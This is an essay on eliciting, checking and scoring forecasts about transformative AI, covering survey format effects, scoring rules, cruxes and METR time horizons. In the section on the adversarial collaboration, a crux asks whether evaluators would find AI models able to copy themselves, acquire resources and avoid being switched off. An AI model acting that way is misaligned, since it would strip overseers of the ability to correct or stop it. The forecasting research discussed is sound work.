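1. Ask how likely the event is by the end of 2030, 2036, 2050 and 2100.
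2. Ask the forecaster to imagine learning that it happened by the end of 2036, and nothing else about it. How likely is it that the system descended from language models?
3. Ask directly for the probability of the whole claim.
4. Multiply the 2036 answer by the route answer, and compare the result with the direct one.

Suppose Maya gives the event 10% by 2030, 40% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. She gives the route 75% and the whole claim 45%. But 0.4 × 0.75 is 0.30, so she has to change at least one of these numbers. Whatever she gives the route, the claim can't be more likely than the 40% she gives the event by 2036, because it can't be true unless the event happens. This is an easy mistake to make, since a detailed story about how AI will develop can feel more likely than the bare statement that it will.

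The interviewer shouldn't just discard the 45%, though, because the 40% may be wrong instead. It helps to tell Maya what her answers imply about 100 possible futures: language models lead to transformative AI in 30, something else does in 10, and nothing does in 60. If 30 seems far too few to her, she may want to raise her probability for the event. The interviewer should also keep her original answers so others can see how much the interview changed them.

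We can also check her probabilities for different dates against each other. She puts 30 percentage points on the six years after 2030 but only 10 on the fourteen years after 2036. This implies that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2036, there is only a 10/60, or 17%, chance that it will happen by 2050. That is reasonable if she expects spending on chips to run into a limit in the 2030s. If she has no such reason, she probably chose round numbers without comparing them.

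The route can also depend on the date. Maya might say that language models are 95% likely to be the source if the event happens by 2030, and 70% likely if it happens between 2031 and 2036. Weighting these by her probabilities for the two periods gives

(0.10 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.40 ≈ 0.76

which is close enough to her 75%.

### "How likely by 2036?" or "By what year?"

Interviewers can name years and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by each one, or name probabilities and ask for the corresponding years. Either way, the answers describe a curve showing how that probability rises over time. A perfectly consistent person would give the same curve in both formats.

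AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on whether they are asked for the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which it reaches a given probability. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of these formats and asked 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years among those who gave probabilities and after 17 years among those who gave years. The survey's well-known date of 2047 comes from averaging the two groups.

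Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers that people had typed in. These were the medians:

| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| In how many years will it be 10%, 50% and 90% likely? | 5, 20, 50 |

The difference is large even for a ten-year forecast. People asked for a probability gave 10% within ten years. The other group reached 10% after five years and 50% after twenty, and a straight line between those two points gives about 23% after ten years.

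The same pattern appears in other surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found an effect of format in all its prediction questions and in its pilot studies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that, in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, people asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for probabilities. Of the factors analysed, which included respondents' demographics and other features of the survey, only the format significantly predicted their answers. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in format shift timelines by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same, slightly less than the 17-year gap in the 2023 survey.

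Nobody has shown which format is more accurate. The 2016 researchers found no clear guidance in the literature, so they averaged the two, and later surveys have done the same. This is a reasonable compromise, but if one format misleads people, half of the average comes from their answers. Comparisons over time are safer. In 2022 the combined forecast reached 50% after 37 years. In 2023 even the slower format gave a shorter time, so researchers did come to expect these machines sooner.

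People also answer differently when asked whether they agree with a statement than when asked for a probability. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that after the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. The second question's two extra years can hardly explain the difference. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

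The simplest remedy is to ask the same person in both formats. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one, to avoid confusing people in a long survey, so no respondent could notice a contradiction. A contradiction is useful in an interview because the person can reconsider their answers. If Maya says 40% by 2036 and then says the event won't be 40% likely until 2045, she can think about which answer she believes.

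It also helps to show people the curve their answers imply. The AI Impacts respondents never saw the curves the researchers fitted to their answers, and many of those curves couldn't pass through all three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski found that such errors made little difference to the combined forecast, but they would matter a great deal to someone being scored on the curve.

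It is also worth randomising the order of the formats, because people may adjust their second answer to fit their first. Randomising doesn't remove this effect, but it lets researchers measure it. For a claim with a fixed deadline, the answer to record is the probability for the end of 2036, because the resolver will judge whether the claim came true by then. The question about years works better as a check.

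### The expert panel's dates for AGI

In spring 2026, members of the expert panel LEAP forecast when a majority of them would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to name a year assuming that this would happen before 2100, and the median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. The institute's announcement of "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance by 2050.

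| Year | Probability, if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. The overall probability by the end of 2036 is below 20%, or about 16% if it rises at a constant rate until 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80% for AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is about 40%.

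These results are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Imagine a panel of three experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

The medians in the middle columns multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall probabilities is 47.5%. If the same three conditional answers were swapped among the experts, so that A gave 80%, B 20% and C 50%, the medians in the middle columns would stay the same, but the overall probabilities would become 76%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

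The same survey contains a figure closer to transformative AI. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Level 9 is the technology of a millennium, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, gives the Industrial Revolution as an example. The average expert put 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, which makes 35% on an impact of at least level 9.

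The 35% is well above the roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. The experts could also be consistent, since AI might transform society without meeting a strict definition of AGI, or before most of the panel agreed that it had. Still, someone looking for expert opinion on the next ten to fifteen years could quote either number from the same survey.

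The panel seems not to have updated its AGI dates since. Its next two waves dealt with AI's dangers and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute describes them in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, respectively.

### Scoring the answers

Forecasters have a reason to give honest probabilities only if honesty gets them the best score. A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The squared error used earlier for Ruth, Tom and Ines, also called the Brier score, is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is

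*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Lower scores are better, and she can change only the first term on the right. That term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

Scoring forecasts by their distance from the truth, without squaring it, doesn't work because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), where lower is better. If *p* is above one half, this falls as *q* rises, so Ruth, who gives the whole claim 0.54, would do best to report 1. Tom, who gives it 0.10, would do best to report 0, so their moderate disagreement would look like a total one.

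The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Here are both scores for Ruth and Tom:

| | Ruth, squared | Tom, squared | Ruth, logarithmic | Tom, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 2.30 |
| Claim false | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a squared error of 1, but an infinite logarithmic score that no later success can offset. Adamczewski notes that many AI Impacts respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. An organiser using the logarithmic rule should therefore limit answers to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%, and say so beforehand.

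We can use the likelihood ratio to measure how much we have learned about who was right, which a score doesn't show directly. The ratio is the probability one person gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other person gave. If the claim comes true, the ratio is 0.54 / 0.10, or 5.4 to 1 in Ruth's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.46, or about 2 to 1 in Tom's.

Suppose an observer initially thinks Ruth's and Tom's views are equally likely to be the better guide. If the claim turns out to be true, the observer should raise the probability for Ruth's view to 84%. If it turns out to be false, the probability for Tom's view should rise to only 66%. Even after ten years, that result wouldn't prove Tom right, because Ruth had also given it a 46% chance. Five independent questions like this, all going Tom's way, would bring the odds in favor of his view to about 29 to 1.

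### When the score comes ten years late

Forecasters have little reason to think hard in 2026 about a question that won't be scored until 2037, and some may not expect to be around to see the score.

A partial remedy is for people to update their forecasts every few months and to average their scores over the time the question is open. This gives more credit to a forecaster who was right in 2028 than to one who changed their mind in 2035. But careless averaging can reward dishonesty. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows this for a rule that weights each score by the fraction of the question's duration in which the person took part. If a question planned for 100 days resolves after ten, people who forecast during those ten days are counted as having taken part for the full duration instead of a tenth of it.

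Early forecasts then matter much more if the event happens soon. To see how much difference this makes, take a simplified ten-year question. A forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the event happens at the end of the first year, a 25% chance that it happens at the end of the tenth, and a 70% chance that it doesn't happen. Her final score is the average squared error over the years in which the question was open. Her forecast for the first year makes up her whole score if the event comes early, but only a tenth of it otherwise. Her best answer for that year is

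(0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.1) ≈ 0.52

although she believes the probability is 0.30. If nothing happens, she can quietly lower it in the second year. On a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, forecasters behaved broadly as this incentive predicts. An organiser can remove it by fixing the weight of each year at one tenth from the start, even if the question closes early. But the final score still comes at the end.

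Another approach is to score today's forecast against a later one. The organiser could pay people according to how close their 2026 forecasts were to the group's median in 2029. This partly makes sense, because a sensible person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she might hold in three years. But it rewards her for predicting the group's opinion instead of reporting her own. If Ruth believes 0.54 but expects the group's median to be 0.25 in 2029, her best answer is 0.25.

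Expert opinion can also change for reasons that have little to do with the event. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in past predictions, in which experts put AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asked them. The evidence comes from a small dataset, but if the habit is real, a forecaster scored against a later survey would do well by giving the same 15-to-25-year estimate.

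Organisers can also score people against each other straight away. In reciprocal scoring, they randomly divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's typical answer. If each group expects the other to try to answer correctly, thinking carefully about the question itself is a good way to predict that answer. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions.

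*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people did ten forecasting tasks. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than people who simply gave their own opinion. Compared with people under a proper scoring rule, they were slightly but not significantly less accurate, and they spent as much time and looked up as many sources. This is encouraging, but the method may work less well for AGI than for questions with known answers, because whole groups can share the same mistake about AGI.

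Reciprocal scoring penalizes people with unusual views the most. In 2016, anyone who expected AI to prove famous theorems within ten years would have lost points by saying so, because hardly anyone in the other group would have agreed. If they had reported the group's answer instead, their own views would have stayed hidden, as with LEAP's question about the three scenarios.

As suggested for that question, organisers can fix this by asking for each person's own probability as well as their prediction about the group. They can pay for the group prediction now and score the personal probability later. People may not put much effort into the unpaid answer, but a reward for agreeing with everyone else won't distort it.

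### What a group's number hides

Organisers usually report one number for a whole group, and the method of calculating it can matter as much as the forecasts. Among AI Impacts respondents who gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, the median was 10% but the mean was 18%. For the full automation of labour, the median was 0% and the mean was 6%. A minority who give high probabilities raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

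The mean also has a flaw, which is that it barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, even though that person now thinks the event is a tenth as likely. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This works well when people choose their small probabilities carefully, but it gives enormous influence to anyone who types 0.1% to mean "no".

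When Adamczewski plotted experts' forecasts for full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. A mean between the two represents almost nobody's forecast. He recommends showing the range as well as the median. After he combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the median probability of full automation by 2048 was 20%, but a quarter of the experts were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%.

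Disagreement on LEAP is also wide. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to differences between experts. For example, they asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The median forecast was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. About ten months after the report was published, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone who had seen only the median would not have known that many experts considered such a result unlikely even with 14 more years.

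Readers tend to simplify results further. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 AI Impacts survey and found seven that reported its forecast for human-level AI. Six gave only the 2047 date for tasks, and one gave both that date and the 2116 date for occupations.

Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues took the 7.6% figure as a sign that people with strong views on the subject did not dominate the survey. It also means that most respondents were giving dates for something they had not thought about extensively.

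LEAP chose its 339 experts for their prominence, and they include highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, so changing the mix would probably not have changed the results much. The 2022 tournament's samples were much smaller. Hadshar reports a median probability of 9% among AI specialists, and 1% among superforecasters, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030. Only five specialists had answered, so one of them changing their mind could have moved their median a long way.

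The group with the best record so far may not be a reliable guide. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most panelists, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

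That is a good reason not to defer to superforecasters about what AI will be able to do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of questions, because the results all come from the same 18 months. A single surprise, that AI improved faster than before, could explain most of them. Forecasters also did better on the economy, where most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been little. The group that best predicted test scores may therefore not be the best at predicting whether AI will transform society by 2036.

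## Finding earlier questions that separate the two sides

Ruth and Tom, who gave transformative AI by the end of 2036 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, won't learn which of them was closer until 2037. A government that wants their advice will have to act long before then. Questions that resolve by 2028 or 2030 can provide earlier evidence. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* points out that forecasts become less accurate as their time horizon grows. It cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose early answers indicate which of several possible futures is coming.

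Most early questions don't separate the two sides. If Ruth and Tom disagree about transformative AI but are both 90% sure that AI will get a near-perfect score on some exam by 2028, they will disagree as much after the exam as before it. They need a crux, which is a question whose answer would bring their forecasts closer together. They can estimate how good a crux is before anybody knows the answer.

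### Measuring a crux

Each person states how likely the early question is to resolve yes, then how likely the final claim is to be true if it does and if it does not. For example, the early question might be whether, by the end of 2029, an AI system will do at least 160 of 200 randomly drawn freelance jobs as well as a person, and the final claim might be that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036.

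| | Yes to the early question | Final claim, given yes | Final claim, given no | Final claim overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Tom | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The last column follows from the others. Ruth's is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60.

Ruth and Tom are 0.40 apart now, and would be 0.27 apart after a yes or 0.17 after a no. To average these two gaps, we need a single probability of a yes on the early question. The Forecasting Research Institute gets it from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ruth's odds are 7 to 3 and Tom's are 3 to 7, so the mean is even odds, a probability of 0.5. The expected gap is 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.22. On average, the answer should narrow the gap by 0.18, almost half.

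Some algebra shows where the 0.18 comes from. Let *r* and *t* be Ruth's and Tom's probabilities for the early question and *m* the mean of the two. If Ruth stays above Tom whatever the answer, the expected closing is

(*r* − *m*) × (Ruth given yes − Ruth given no) + (*m* − *t*) × (Tom given yes − Tom given no)

which is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18. If they gave the early question the same probability, *r*, *t* and *m* would be equal and the result would be zero, however much the answer might change either person's mind. That is what goes wrong with the exam. The two sides have to give the early question different numbers, and at least one of them has to think the answer matters.

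This method assumes that people can predict how they would change their minds. An organiser can check this by asking them again for the probability of the final outcome once the early question has resolved.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The institute developed this measure to study a different disagreement, over whether AI will destroy humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" they ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Of the eleven "skeptical" participants, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists.

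They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online, with a one-to-one video call every two weeks between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They proposed cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030 and forecast the best of them. Most of these forecasts took about ten minutes each, and four took about an hour each. The final question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

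The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

The best crux was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluators now called METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, the numbers were:

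| | Yes to the crux | Catastrophe, given yes | Catastrophe, given no | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Blake | 15.0% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |

A yes would widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points. They got this figure by measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it fell by 5.35%, and applying that percentage to the gap. Weighting the two gaps directly, as for Ruth and Tom, gives about 1.0. By either method, nearly all of the change comes from Yael worrying less if the evaluators find nothing, while Blake's forecast hardly changes.

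Some questions would make people disagree more. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant, gave this a 20% chance. Riley's own estimate of the risk would fall from 30% to 15% if it happened and rise to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, the sceptic paired with Riley, gave it a 1% chance and was certain enough that nothing would change her mind. The pooled probability is about 5%, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire doesn't change her estimate.

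Questions on popular topics were poor at separating the two sides. Learning whether American growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 would not have changed the median participant's view on either side. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030 than the concerned group did (20% against 10%). AI now proves famous open theorems, but by the participants' own account this should have done little to settle their argument.

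### What carries over to arrival dates

The discouraging 5% figure probably doesn't apply to a forecast for 2036. In 2023 the participants were looking for questions that would resolve within seven years, while the outcome they disagreed about was up to 77 years away. A question that resolves in 2030 covers nearly half the time to 2036. The sceptics' forecasts were also too low for them to expect a large change. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of rising above 1%. Tom, at 20%, can move a long way in either direction.

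The two groups also had similar expectations about when capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. Questions about AI's abilities were therefore poor cruxes for them, though the same questions could work much better for people who disagree about those abilities. The groups evidently disagreed far more about AI's effects. Their median probabilities that world output would jump by 15% in a year by 2070 were 43% and 2%.

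The Forecasting Research Institute suggests a more general reason for low expectations, which is that people would already disagree less if a single question could settle a large disagreement. This is plausible but not mathematically necessary, as Ruth and Tom's example shows. It suggests using several questions, but their effects don't simply add up, because an AI that passes one test is more likely to pass the others. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would update on several results at once.

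The institute's method of finding questions is worth copying. For a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI specialists, about events that would change their minds, and turned the responses into 75 questions. Eight expert forecasters then judged how much they would learn about the risk of extinction from the answer to each question. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. A well-known bet on the Turing test provided only 0.27% of the information that the forecasters would get from knowing the final outcome. The factor of nine is rough because only eight forecasters took part, but asking people what would change their minds is clearly better than picking a famous test.

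### Four doubts about language models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that language models can become continual learners, systems that keep acquiring knowledge and skills for as long as they run. A model trained to imitate text learns what people have already written. Readers discussing his argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten took him to mean that later reinforcement learning can't turn such a model into a continual learner, so the system has to be one from the start.

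One reader replied that language models stopped being pure imitators some time ago, since reinforcement learning already changes their weights as they attempt tasks. On this view, developers then freeze the weights before release largely for practical reasons. A company that let its copy of a model learn on the job would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one, which now happens every few months. This explains why nobody sells a continual learner, but it doesn't show that anybody could build a good one. Another reader pointed out that an agent learning 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns in five or ten.

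Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model of how the physical world behaves and how actions change it. He thinks text is a poor source for one and wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data. The usual reply is Agüera y Arcas's argument that predicting text well already requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. That argument is stronger for facts and reasoning than for physical tasks such as handling a wet plate.

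François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By that definition, a model that does well on tasks resembling its training data has shown skill but may have shown very little intelligence. Gary Marcus's main complaint is that language models are unreliable. He argues that they produce plausible text without checking it against an explicit account of what is true, so they will keep making things up until developers combine them with other methods. Those who disagree reply that errors are becoming rarer and that software around the model can catch many of the rest.

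### Whether a new approach would take long

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander responds to such doubts by supposing that language models can't become AGI and asking how long the next big idea would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something *a* years old a probability of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more years. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

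Over ten years, the same rule gives a 53% chance (10/19) of an advance as big as the transformer and a 38% chance (10/26) of one as big as deep learning. These estimates are rough because each rests on a single interval and on Alexander's choice of landmarks. His list also includes the step-by-step reasoning that developers introduced in 2024. Someone who thought AGI needed one more advance of that size would get 83% (10/12).

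An invention also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the next approach would take less time, because companies already have enormous computing capacity and could move it to whatever worked. He also expects them not to pursue new approaches as long as larger language models keep improving, then to try many at once.

This is a good answer to Tom, who doubts the date, but it gives Ines, who expects transformative AI soon by another route, no reason to change her mind. If language models stall in 2029 and a new approach takes over, Alexander's argument about the date could still turn out right, while Ruth would be wrong about the route. The early questions therefore have to test whether a new paradigm is needed separately from whether the wait will be long, though people often cite the first as a reason to expect the second.

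### Turning the doubts into dated questions

Ruth and Ines could usefully disagree on the following four questions. The probabilities are invented, and each question is about systems developed from language models.

| Doubt | Question | Ruth | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | By the end of 2028, will an agent that spends three months at a firm with unpublished procedures improve as much as a human trainee? | 0.7 | 0.2 |
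| World models | By the end of 2029, will such a system control the best robot in a trial of housework in 20 unfamiliar homes? | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Novel tasks | When judges publish a new set of puzzle environments in 2028, will a model already on sale solve at least half as many as the average person? | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reliability | By the end of 2028, will one system do 300 ordinary office tasks in a row without a serious error? | 0.5 | 0.1 |

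Nobody has answered the first question. Benaich's prediction about agents that improve after a month at work is similar, but it doesn't allow changes to the underlying model, so the agent would have to improve by keeping notes or something like them. Byrnes might not call that continual learning. The question in the table is therefore about how much the agent improves, and Ruth and Ines should agree beforehand that notes are allowed.

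The question about robots is also open. The latest evidence on reliability favours Marcus. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. But Marcus's doubt is about what language models can ever do, and today's failures can't confirm it unless it has a deadline.

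These questions would separate Ruth from Tom less well, because his doubts may be about the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests watching whether AI spreads from technology and finance into regulated work such as health care, whether pay gaps between occupations shrink, and whether research output starts to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers. The article gives no thresholds or dates, so both sides could find encouragement in almost any figures. A question writer could ask whether at least 40% of American health-care firms will tell the Census Bureau by the end of 2029 that they use AI. In May 2026, the article put AI use below 10% in most sectors.

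### What ARC-AGI-3 has settled

An easier version of the question about novel tasks already has an answer. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

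Even a score of 70.3% disproves any prediction made in March that language models would still be unable to solve such puzzles by the end of the year. The score is weaker evidence about Chollet's general claim. Developers had eight months to see what kind of puzzle the test contained and could train their models on similar ones, which is preparation that a person seeing the puzzles for the first time doesn't have.

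That is why the question in the table uses the score on the day the puzzles come out. First-day scores have their own bias, since designers naturally keep puzzles that current models fail. The rules should forbid designers from testing the puzzles on any AI beforehand, because otherwise a score near zero may show only that the designers were good at finding weaknesses.

One reader of Alexander's post described a related doubt, that language models can extend a pattern but can't take it in a completely new direction. Another replied that people are bad at this too. Recent mathematical proofs count against the strongest form of the doubt, though people still guided some of the work.

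### Blocking the escapes

After a result like this, a sceptic can say that the system that passed is no longer a language model. One of Alexander's readers has already written that language models are intrinsically limited but that current AIs have stopped being language models. An enthusiast can instead call any successful system a language model, because it processes tokens or because its makers once worked on chatbots. If both replies are allowed, neither side has to change its mind, whatever the result.

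The rule for descent suggested earlier blocks most of this, provided that both sides accept it before they give their numbers:

> A system counts as a language model if and only if the network that does most of its reasoning and planning began with pre-training mainly on text. Later reinforcement learning, tools, notes and memory do not disqualify it, and what its developer calls it does not matter.

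The second sentence prevents Ines from dismissing a success because the model had a notebook. The third prevents Ruth from counting a network as a language model when it learned from video and only consults a small language model to read. Each of them should also describe one realistic system that would count against her. If Ruth can't think of any successful AI that wouldn't be a language model, her claim that success will come from language models rules nothing out.

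It also helps to ask every early question twice, once about any AI system and once about systems that meet the rule. If a robot passes the trial in 20 homes and its main network never trained on text, the first answer is yes and the second is no. Ines can then cite the result as evidence for her view without having to argue after the event that it counts.

The question needs a separate rule for which setups are allowed, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. A rule allowing "any setup that contains no hints about particular puzzles" would permit a good deal of adaptation, while one requiring "the organiser's standard setup" would permit none.

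### METR's time horizon

Some early indicators provide a running measurement instead of a single yes or no. The best known is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

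Here *t* is the time a person takes to do a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *b* is 1. Horizons measure how long tasks take people, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

The horizon is useful because it gives a new reading every few months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had at one point thought very fast progress might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. That didn't happen, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically.

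Cotra's experience was the reverse. In January 2026, when the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By 5 March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Someone who had treated the absence of an eight-hour horizon in August 2025 as strong evidence of slow progress would have had to reverse that judgement about seven months later. Giving conditional probabilities for several dates is safer than relying on one.

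Forecasters disagree about this measure. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected a horizon of between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

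The measurements are getting less reliable as the horizons get longer. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that took people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A later analysis by METR (2026) suggested that one correction to the model might lower the leading systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

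In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the old trend in a straight line should allow for this difference.

A question about an eight-hour horizon should therefore specify whether the central estimate or the lower end of the interval has to pass eight hours. It should also name a replacement to use if METR can no longer measure horizons that long. Even then, the answer may not change Marcus's mind, because an agent that succeeds at each stage of a ten-stage project with a probability of 0.8 finishes the whole project only 11% of the time. At 0.99 per stage, it would finish 90% of the time. A 99% horizon would be a better crux for reliability,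 but METR would need far more tasks to measure it.

### Cotra's ten tasks

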